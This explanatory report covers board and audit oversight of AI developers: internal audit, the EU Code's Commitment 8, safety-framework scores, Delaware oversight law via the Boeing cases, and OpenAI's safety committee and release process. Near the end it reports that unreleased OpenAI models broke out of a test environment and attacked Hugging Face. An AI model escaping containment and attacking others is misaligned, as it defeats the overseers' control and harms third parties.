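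The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that link it with stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. These links are mostly associations, and may partly reflect that well-run companies are more likely to have good audit teams. Schuett could not study internal audit at AI developers because none appeared to have an internal audit function at the time.

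### How a developer could set up internal audit

Schuett left open how a developer would do this in practice. Gomez and colleagues addressed that question in December 2025 by setting out the choices a company would face on scope, staffing, frequency and access.

The chief audit executive would propose a plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board would approve it. The plan could cover the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or the company's decision-making. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most, need scarce specialists and can delay a release. They also don't protect against model theft. Audits of the surrounding systems rely largely on ordinary IT and security skills and rarely delay a release. Audits of decision-making are the cheapest.

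Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining checks at all three levels, because a check at one level can reveal a failure at another. A developer that already pays outside specialists to test its models should probably begin by checking its systems and decision-making, which those specialists rarely examine.

The company could employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or do both. Employees are less of a security risk, but an outside firm may be more independent. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, with a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists and controls what each can see. This looks sensible given the shortage of people with both skills, although the company would still choose and pay the specialists.

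Audits could take place once a year, every few months, at short notice or continuously. Gomez and colleagues recommend different frequencies for different subjects, since findings about a model go out of date fastest.

The hardest choice is how much access to give auditors. They could see only policies and organisation charts, or also internal reports and the design of controls. A third level would add staff interviews and incident records, and the fullest would let auditors examine logs, code and test results directly. Each level gives the board better assurance but raises the risk of a leak. A developer could reduce that risk by giving each auditor only the access they need, setting time limits, or having them work in a secure room. But auditors should see more than policies and organisation charts, as the Equifax case shows.

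### Commitment 8 of the EU Code of Practice

The EU has written much of this structure into its *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI. Under Commitment 8, developers of the most advanced models agree to assign clear responsibility for "systemic risks", the severe, large-scale risks these models could create. The Code divides the work into four responsibilities and gives examples of who could hold each.

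| Responsibility | What it involves | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces the risks | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | The executives in charge of research or products, with managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking that work, including by carrying out risk assessments | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development |
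| Assurance | Telling the overseers whether the company's processes are adequate | A chief audit executive or similar, with an internal audit team or equivalent, and outside help where appropriate |

Ownership, support and assurance correspond closely to the three lines, with the board above them. A developer that follows these examples can presume it has met this part of the commitment, but may choose another arrangement that suits its structure. Smaller companies can do less. For example, they may give oversight to a single director and have the board review the company's processes periodically instead of appointing an auditor.

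The rule that the risk executive must not also run research or products is the strongest part of the commitment. It would prevent an arrangement like the airline's, in which the same executive wanted the launch and reported on its safety. But Commitment 8 doesn't settle whom the risk executive reports to, so it could be a chief executive who is just as eager to launch.

The Code calls the people who direct a company its "management body", and separates their executive role from their supervisory one. Those in the supervisory role, who in many companies are the non-executive directors, receive the assurance. Commitment 8 entitles them to hear whether the company's processes are adequate, which is different from whether a particular model is safe. Under Commitment 7, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before release. Commitment 8 doesn't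 require anyone to give that report to the directors, so a board that wants it should ask for it.

The management body must also make sure people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A risk team that has to borrow computing power from the research team may be unable to repeat a test before a launch.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a web page that the Commission keeps up to date, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code:

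- **US technology companies:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and Writer
- **Other companies:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Linagora, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which includes Commitment 8. Meta refused to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The list makes Commitment 8 look more widely used than it is, because the safety chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

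Meta did not sign the voluntary Code of Practice, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act's binding duties. Those duties began to apply in August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them was due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### What developers promise in their safety frameworks

Developers promise much less in their own policies than the Code's examples describe. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A framework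 scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed the scores.

The table gives the scores for internal audit, outside audit and a board committee that oversees risk. The last column is the average score across all the governance criteria, weighted by importance.

| Company | Internal audit | Outside audit | Board risk committee | Governance overall |
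|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% | 49% |
| G42 | 25% | 90% | 0% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Nvidia | 0% | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| Amazon | 0% | 50% | 0% | 21% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% | 0% | 16% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 0% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
| Magic | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% | 0% | 7% |

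Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft did best because its framework is subject to "independent internal audit", but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors examine the risks or only check that staff follow the procedures. Anthropic's outside reviews covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic ran a test on time without assessing whether the test was any good.

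The scores cover only published documents, and a company may do more or less than it has published. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so Amazon, Meta and Nvidia very probably have internal auditors. They scored zero because their frameworks give those auditors no role in AI safety. Companies may also describe their governance in other documents. Anthropic, for example, published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, which the researchers did not score.

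Some of the scores are also out of date or open to question. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, then gave that framework the highest score for outside audit. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

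The study also shows that some roles can be hard to place in the three lines. Only Anthropic scored well for having an executive risk officer, because of its Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer oversees how the company carries out its safety policy, which is a job for the risk team, but also approves decisions to train and release models, so Stelling and colleagues could not tell which line the post belonged to. An officer who approves a release and then reports on whether it was safe is partly checking their own work.

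OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. It scored 90% as an advisory committee but 50% for its ability to challenge management, because OpenAI's leaders can ignore its advice and make decisions without it.

A framework that combined the best score on each governance criterion would reach 75%, while the median company scored 20%. This was the widest gap among the four areas the researchers examined. They suggest that the methods already exist, in banks and elsewhere, but that most developers have not adopted them. For risk analysis, the best combined score was only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet has a good method to copy.

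### Evidence from banks

Banks are a useful comparison because many had separate risk teams before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at large US bank holding companies (companies that own banks). The index included whether the company had a chief risk officer and, as a sign of that officer's standing, how their pay compared with the chief executive's.

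Companies with a higher score before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, less exposure to extreme losses, and better profits and share returns. From 1995 to 2010, companies with a higher score in one year also tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses the next year.

This is better evidence than a survey of opinions, because it compares companies' structures with their results. But the companies chose their own structures. A cautious bank might both give its risk officer more power and avoid risky loans, without the first causing the second. The index also measures the standing of risk teams, so it is weak evidence about internal auditors. And a bank pays for many of its own bad loans, whereas much of the harm from an AI system may fall on people outside the company, so executives have less reason to listen to the teams that check their work.

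US bank regulators say a risk team should provide "effective challenge". They kept this idea in April 2026 when they replaced their 2011 guidance on the models that banks use. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the people who challenge a model need enough expertise to criticise it, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed, which the airline's engineer lacked despite having the expertise.

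The Federal Reserve and the other regulators state in their guidance that the quality of a check depends on how rigorous it is, not on how the bank organises its risk function. This is a warning against relying too heavily on the three lines model, since a separate team that approves everything is a worse check than a demanding colleague on the developer's own team. The regulators still ask for independence, and they warn about conflicts of interest between the people who develop a model and those who check it. The most reasonable reading is that separation makes an honest check more likely but can't guarantee one. The regulators also expect internal auditors to examine whether the checking is rigorous, not to repeat it.

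The new guidance is weaker than the UK's rules on bank models. It is not enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It also leaves out generative and agentic AI, because the regulators consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of such systems. They had not done so by July, when *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, described the request as planned. A large US bank therefore has official guidance on how to challenge a conventional credit-scoring model,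 but has to decide for itself what effective challenge requires for an AI agent that handles loan applications.

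## The case for the board: directors' legal duty to oversee

Only the board can overrule the chief executive. A chief risk officer can object to a launch and an internal auditor can criticise it, but directors can order the company to delay or withdraw a model, and they can dismiss the chief executive. Supporters of board oversight conclude that directors must hold final responsibility for any risk central to the business, because a chief executive could ignore objections from anyone below the board.

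The other arrangements also depend on the board. Internal auditors rely on directors to protect their independence, and a system owner who refuses a launch may need directors to back the refusal. In Bovens's terms, the board is the forum to which the chief executive must explain their conduct. Directors need a forum too, and in the United States the courts partly serve as one, because shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee the company.

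### How Delaware's duty of oversight developed

Most large US public companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's courts decide their directors' legal duties. Until *Caremark* (1996), directors could largely wait for signs of wrongdoing before looking into it. Caremark International, a health-care company, had pleaded guilty to fraud and paid about $250 million over payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and its shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system that brings them the information they need. Lawyers still call lawsuits over this duty Caremark claims. Allen warned that such a claim was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win (Ervine, 2026, *Duty of Oversight*).

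The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The shareholders lost, because the bank had a reasonable reporting system and the directors did not know it had failed. The court set out two ways in which directors can breach the duty:

- **Having no system.** The directors "utterly failed" to put any reporting system or controls in place.
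- **Ignoring the system.** The company has a reporting system, but the directors consciously fail to monitor it, for example by disregarding serious warnings (lawyers call these "red flags").

The court treated both as disloyalty to the company, which is more serious than carelessness. A Delaware company can exempt its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. The classification also makes claims much harder to win, because shareholders have to show more than gross negligence. They have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

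*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty stricter for a company's most important risks. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its shareholders alleged that no board committee oversaw food safety, the board had no regular schedule for discussing it, and no rule required managers to report on it. Managers had received test results showing listeria, but the results did not reach the board. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that only made ice cream. Blue Bell replied that it had followed the government's food-safety rules, but the court rejected this defence because a company can follow those rules while its directors have no way of knowing whether the food is safe.

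Judges have since applied the same reasoning to a drug company's clinical trials and a car parts company's accounts, according to Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*.

In *McDonald's* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's company cases, held that executives also have a duty to oversee. They must gather information and pass serious warnings upwards, though usually only within their own area. Shareholders had alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's global head of personnel, ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the warnings. A head of research at an AI developer who hid a failed safety test could therefore be liable even if the directors were not.

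Most Caremark claims fail before trial. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so they must either ask the board to bring the lawsuit or show, with specific facts, that too many directors could not consider the request fairly, usually because those directors face a substantial risk of liability themselves. Shareholders often find these facts by using their right to inspect company records. They need "fairly extreme facts", according to the law firm Skadden in *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026). A lawsuit over Meta's handling of users' privacy went to trial in July 2025 and settled on the second day. It was perhaps the first Caremark trial to involve a director of a public company, Yehonatan Shiman wrote on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog.

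### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Boeing case is the most useful one for AI oversight because it concerned safety evidence that never reached the directors. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor.

Shareholders sued, and the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) set out what they alleged about the board:

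- No committee was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee handled risk, but concentrated on financial risk.
- Airplane safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda.
- No rule required managers to pass safety reports up to the board. Managers reported when they chose to, and mostly sent good news.
- Employees' safety complaints had no route to the directors.

Before the first crash, managers had seen warning signs about the aircraft that the board had not seen. According to the complaint, directors treated the crash largely as a public relations problem. In February 2019 they decided to put off an internal investigation, and the second crash followed in March.

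Judge Morgan Zurn let the shareholders proceed on both grounds because they had plausibly alleged that Boeing's board had no system for overseeing safety, and that the directors then ignored the obvious warning of the first crash. Zurn had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, and no court later tested them because Boeing's directors settled.

Under the settlement, the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, one of the largest payments ever in a lawsuit of this kind. Boeing also agreed to keep a board committee on aerospace safety, have at least three directors with relevant expertise, set up a safety organisation that reports to that committee, and separate the jobs of chair and chief executive.

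### Boeing's second lawsuit

In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 at about 15,000 feet, causing minor injuries to eight people. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to make a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 the same judge dismissed the case. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, wrote that the board now discussed airplane safety at every meeting. Its safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024.

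In 95 pages of their complaint, the shareholders described reports the directors had received on problems such as inexperienced workers, faulty parts from a supplier and tools left inside aircraft. They argued that almost every report was a warning the board had ignored. Zurn replied that treating reports this way would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". A warning counts only if it clearly calls for the board to act and is closely related to the harm that follows. Most of these reports described general risks that managers were already working on.

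However, employees were still wrongly certifying that they had completed manufacturing steps. Directors learned in 2023 that the problem was no better than in 2021, despite new training and other measures. Zurn still found no bad faith, because managers were paying close attention and changing their approach. A board can therefore be safe from liability even if it receives the same bad result for three years, as long as managers keep trying to fix the problem.

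Lawyers disagree about how much the decision changes. Skadden says it "reinforces with clarity" existing law, whereas the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* describes it as narrower than other recent rulings.

The two lawsuits give mixed evidence on whether the threat of liability improves safety. Boeing's board received much more information after the crashes, and the threat of liability probably helped bring about that change, along with pressure from regulators and prosecutors. But better reporting did not prevent the door plug failure. The workers had made no record of removing the bolts, so no report could have told the directors that the bolts were missing.

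### When AI is mission critical

A company's AI is most likely to be mission critical if the company depends on it and a failure could seriously harm people or break an important law. For an AI developer, model safety is much like food safety at Blue Bell. A bank that uses AI to decide most of its loans could be in a similar position, because unlawful discrimination could threaten its business. An airline's refund chatbot probably isn't mission critical, since an error costs the airline a few hundred dollars and doesn't affect flight safety.

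Companies' own risk disclosures are a poor guide to how serious a risk AI poses to them. Nearly 75% of S&P 500 companies have named AI as a material risk to their business, according to Thompson and colleagues, but public companies list dozens of material risks, few of which could destroy the company.

Courts have not decided how the test applies to AI. In *AI in the Boardroom*, Bafus, Bell and Grasso (2026) of the law firm Fenwick & West expect courts to treat AI somewhat like cybersecurity. In a 2021 case about the theft of guests' data from the hotel company Marriott, the Court of Chancery said that boards' oversight had to evolve as cybersecurity risks and laws did, but it dismissed the claim.

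A later cybersecurity case was even less encouraging for shareholders. Hackers had used SolarWinds' software to break into its customers' systems, and shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. The court dismissed the claim in 2022, although cybersecurity was central to the company's business and a board committee had been slow to report on it. The judge noted that no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor a business risk, as opposed to a legal one.

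### What a reporting system for AI needs

The Boeing cases suggest the minimum that an AI developer's board should set up. The table compares the board that shareholders described in the first lawsuit with the later one, and adds a possible AI equivalent.

| | Boeing before the crashes, as alleged | Boeing by 2022–2024 | An AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | None responsible for airplane safety | A safety committee of independent directors | A committee with AI safety in its written duties |
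| Agenda | No regular discussion of safety | Safety at every board meeting | Test results, incidents and overdue fixes at every meeting |
| Serious incidents | Managers chose what to report | The aim was to tell directors within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable | A written list of events that managers must report, with a deadline |
| Staff concerns | No route to the board | Regular reports on a confidential programme for staff | A route that the research and product teams do not control |

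The third row is especially important. According to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026), the Court of Chancery let a claim over the failed drug company Teligent proceed in September 2025 because a system that lets managers decide whether and when to report on compliance does not meet the duty's minimum standard. The ruling partly answers Sharpe's concern that outside directors know only what managers choose to tell them. Directors do not have to see every test, but the duty requires some reports to reach them whether or not managers want to send them.

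Bafus and colleagues also want the board to confirm that each AI system has an owner, that the company records how AI makes decisions, and that staff can challenge those decisions. They raise a newer problem for companies that use AI to look for risks and alert the board. Directors of these companies need to know what the AI checks for and whether it works. They could compare its warnings with those from auditors and regulators, since the AI won't show them when it has missed a problem.

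The duty could apply to the hypothetical developer whose new model went over the limit for hacking tasks. Company policy requires stronger security for such a model. If no rule required anyone to tell the board, no committee covered model safety, and hackers later stole the model, shareholders could argue that the directors had no reporting system for a mission-critical risk.

Now suppose the directors receive the result, discuss it for half an hour, and approve the launch because managers promise to improve security within two months. Hackers steal the model in the first month. The directors ignored the company's policy and made a bad decision, but they would very probably win in court because they considered the risk and chose a response. Their defence would be much weaker if they knew the law required the stronger security, since directors may not knowingly let the company break the law.

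### No ruling on AI so far

No Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI by 14 May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). There appears to have been no ruling since, and no prominent lawsuit making such a claim, although a new shareholder complaint could easily attract little attention.

Two recent lawsuits come close to a claim that directors failed to oversee AI. *UnitedHealth Investor Suit Alleges Security, Governance Lapses* (Tozzi and Voreacos, August 2026) reports that investors accused UnitedHealth's directors of ignoring security and governance risks for years before failures that cost the company billions. That suit concerns oversight of security rather than AI. In the second, a federal judge in New York let investors proceed with part of a claim that the pharmacy and insurance company CVS misled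 them about the effects of its use of AI, according to Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions*. Because that claim is about what the company told investors, not how its directors oversaw AI, investors can win by showing that its public statements were misleading, which is usually easier than showing that directors acted in bad faith.

### How many boards give AI to a committee

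Nearly half of Fortune 100 boards use a committee for AI, such as the audit or governance committee, but the practice seems less common outside the largest US companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* cites a 2025 survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors in which 27% of boards had formally added AI to a committee's written duties, and a 2026 survey in which 26% discussed AI at every meeting. Some of the post's writers advise boards on AI, so they have some interest in finding a gap in oversight.

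Boards that haven't assigned AI to a committee may still be meeting their duty. All the directors can discuss AI together, and a company that barely uses AI doesn't need a committee for it. Having a committee also doesn't guarantee oversight. SolarWinds had one responsible for cybersecurity, but it allegedly reported nothing to the full board about the subject for two years. A shareholder would learn more about whether a board takes AI seriously from how often the committee meets on AI and what managers must report to it.

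### Objections to relying on the duty

The duty is much stronger for illegal conduct than for conduct that is dangerous but legal. Delaware judges are reluctant to punish directors for business decisions that turn out badly, because they don't want to judge with hindsight or discourage companies from taking reasonable risks. In the SolarWinds case, this reluctance protected directors whose oversight looked poor. Directors of an AI developer would likewise have little to fear from a Caremark claim if the company released a model with a dangerous ability that no law prohibits.

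Many harmful uses of AI are already illegal. A lender that discriminates breaks the law whether a person or a model makes the decision. New AI laws also widen the board's duty automatically, because the board must try to make sure the company meets each new requirement. In *Marchand*, Blue Bell's compliance with food-safety rules did not excuse its board's lack of safety oversight. These points narrow the gap in the duty but do not close it for the newest dangers, which legislators have usually not yet addressed.

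Another objection is that the duty protects shareholders, not the public. In the first Boeing case, the $237.5 million went to the company, and the families of the people who died had to seek compensation elsewhere. Supporters reply that harming people is usually expensive for a company (Boeing's crashes cost it billions), so directors who protect the company will often protect the public too.

That reply is weaker for very large harms. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion, and a launch would earn it $1 billion but carries a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The average cost to society is $2 billion, twice the gain. But shareholders can lose only the $50 billion the company is worth, so their average loss is $0.5 billion, and the launch looks worthwhile to them. A director who thinks only of shareholders' returns could approve it in good faith, so a duty to shareholders is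 not enough by itself for catastrophic risks.

Critics also worry that the duty rewards paperwork. After the first Boeing ruling, the law firm Weil advised directors to document their oversight in a form they could show to shareholders who ask for records, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021). The second ruling supported that advice, since the long record of reports helped the directors win. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) also recommends that boards record how they engage with each risk as they do so.

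Some of this paperwork is useful because a board can't honestly record a safety discussion without having one. Boeing's directors allegedly had no regular safety discussions before the crashes. The record in the second case also included decisions to postpone production targets when Boeing had problems with staffing, quality and suppliers. Directors of an AI company could apply the same standard to themselves by asking which launches they had delayed, or which safeguards they had paid for, because of a safety report. If there are none, the reports may be protecting the directors more than anyone else.

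The duty also covers only companies that stay incorporated in Delaware. Tesla reincorporated in Texas in 2024, and other states are trying to attract companies by promising more lenient treatment of directors. Delaware's judges therefore have some reason not to make the duty much stricter.

UK law is stricter about incompetence. Directors owe their company reasonable care, skill and diligence, and they can breach this duty without acting in bad faith. In 1995 a single trader, Nick Leeson, brought down Barings Bank with losses of more than £800 million. An English court later banned three former Barings directors from running companies for several years because they had failed to supervise his trading properly, though it did not find them dishonest. It held that directors may delegate work but must still understand the business well enough to supervise the people who do it. The same failings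 would probably not have breached Delaware's duty of oversight unless the directors knew they were neglecting their job.

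## How AI developers have arranged board-level safety oversight

Directors who think only of shareholders can reasonably approve a launch that puts the public at far greater risk than the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to address this by giving some control to people who do not answer to shareholders, through a nonprofit foundation at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) rely on ordinary company boards. At Meta, SpaceX and Google's parent company, founders also hold enough votes to replace the directors.

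AI developers' safety policies commonly include commitments to some internal and external oversight, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The policies differ greatly in who decides whether to release a model, who can overrule that decision, and what the board sees beforehand.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

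OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Four directors led it, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the other five members were senior employees, such as the heads of security and preparedness (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine original members were therefore reviewing the safety of their own employer.

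The committee spent 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safeguards, and in September 2024 the board made it independent of management. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman had left the committee. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were the chief executive of the website Quora, a retired US Army general and a former general counsel of Sony, so Kolter was the committee's only AI researcher.

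OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) also gave the committee the power, "along with the full board", to delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. That wording left it unclear whether the committee could act alone if the other directors disagreed.

### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI began as a nonprofit but came to do most of its business through a for-profit subsidiary. Its first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of that business, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pressed OpenAI to change it. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as a profit motive. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole right to appoint the company's directors and can also remove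 them.

The two states agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the signed agreement published by the California Attorney General (2025) both include these:

- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not to the company.
- The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.
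- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but can attend all its board and committee meetings. The chair receives the information that the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are sent about safety.

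California also required a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. That right goes further than the power to delay a launch, because the company needs the committee's agreement before it acts.

The third commitment covers launches that are worthwhile for shareholders but too dangerous for everyone else. Under it, a director could not count profit as a reason to launch, but the rule does not settle whether a launch is safe. The director could still argue that the model would cure diseases or that a more careless company would otherwise release one first.

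The fourth commitment entitles Kolter to whatever the company's directors receive. If managers keep a failed test from those directors, Kolter isn't entitled to it under this commitment either, and the committee has to find out about the test some other way.

California can enforce these commitments by taking a dispute to a court in San Francisco, whereas the duty of oversight depends on shareholders to enforce it. OpenAI must tell the state in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. Senior company staff must be available to meet California officials every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available twice a year. The agreement schedules no meetings with the Safety and Security Committee, which would know most about whether the company was keeping its safety promises.

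### Whether the Foundation is independent of the company

Critics doubted that the Foundation would use its powers. One of them, Weissman, called its control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision would count against Weissman's view only if the Foundation, rather than the company's managers, had insisted on it.

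Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports a more specific criticism from Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring. Hedley pointed out that the Foundation and the company had identical boards apart from Kolter. Every other member of the Safety and Security Committee therefore also sat on the company's board, and might have to judge on the committee whether they had been right to approve a launch as company directors. California requires directors with both roles to have annual training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps to provide it.

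Even so, Not for Private Gain, the campaign Hedley had helped organise, saw value in what the states had won. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, although it still considered the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. This seems a fair judgement. The committee has unusually strong formal powers, and its main weakness is that so many of the same people sit on both boards.

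The states had foreseen this problem. Delaware's conditions gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who did not sit on the company's board. In September 2026, shortly before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. (Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as people intend.)

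Christiano also joined the Safety and Security Committee, giving it a second specialist. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company, but the Foundation described the role at the company as a non-voting observer. With a full seat on the company's board, Christiano would not have counted towards the two directors Delaware requires.

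California's slightly different wording calls for at least one "current" Foundation director, besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. On a strict reading, "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, and Christiano was not. California may well accept the appointment anyway, since it achieves the same purpose.

Christiano also works for the US government as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. According to a footnote in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Christiano, as a senior technical adviser, will stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. This presumably applies to the government job, since a committee member could not oversee OpenAI while avoiding every matter related to it. The recusal prevents Christiano from testing OpenAI's models for the government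 while overseeing them for the Foundation, but the government also loses one of its most experienced people for that work.

### How OpenAI decides to release a model

Most of the work happens well below the committee. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the process for models that might cause "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers models' ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and speed up AI research. OpenAI manages less severe harms separately.

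| Step | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Test | OpenAI staff | Run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model crosses a risk threshold, a Safeguards Report explains how OpenAI will contain the danger and what risk remains |
| Recommend | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments | Decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, asks for deeper tests if unsure, and advises on whether the safeguards are good enough |
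| Decide | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses | Approves or refuses the release and accepts any remaining risk |
| Oversee | The Safety and Security Committee | Reviews decisions and can demand reports |
| Overrule | The board | Can reverse a decision or order a different course |

The advisory group depends heavily on the person it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair, and members serve for one year unless reappointed. A member who objects to a profitable launch might not be reappointed, and the leadership can also make decisions without the group.

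The last two rows are out of date. OpenAI's framework, published in April 2025, lets the board reverse a decision. The agreement with California, signed six months later, lets the committee itself halt a release. OpenAI would have to follow the agreement if the two conflicted, but an employee who read only the framework might not realise how much power the committee has.

The framework is also vague about what the committee sees. The committee has "visibility into processes" and can ask for reports, but nobody has to send it the Capabilities Report or the advisory group's recommendation. OpenAI promised more in its 2024 announcement. Its leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for each major release, and the committee would get regular technical reports, including on monitoring after release, and have regular contact with the safety and security teams.

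Contact with those teams is probably the most valuable of these promises, because without it the committee would hear about a model mainly from the leaders who had decided to release it. OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits on very sensitive material. A committee member can demand much more, but first has to know there is something to ask about.

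Another weakness is that the process concentrates on releases, although a model can do harm before it is released. In 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The committee oversees the development of OpenAI's models as well as their release, but its clearest power, to halt a release, would not have stopped that attack.

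In response, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 and adding safeguards earlier in development, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring staff to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large training run that teaches a model by rewarding it. If the new rules require this, they should also specify who can refuse to let the training continue and whether the committee sees the documents.

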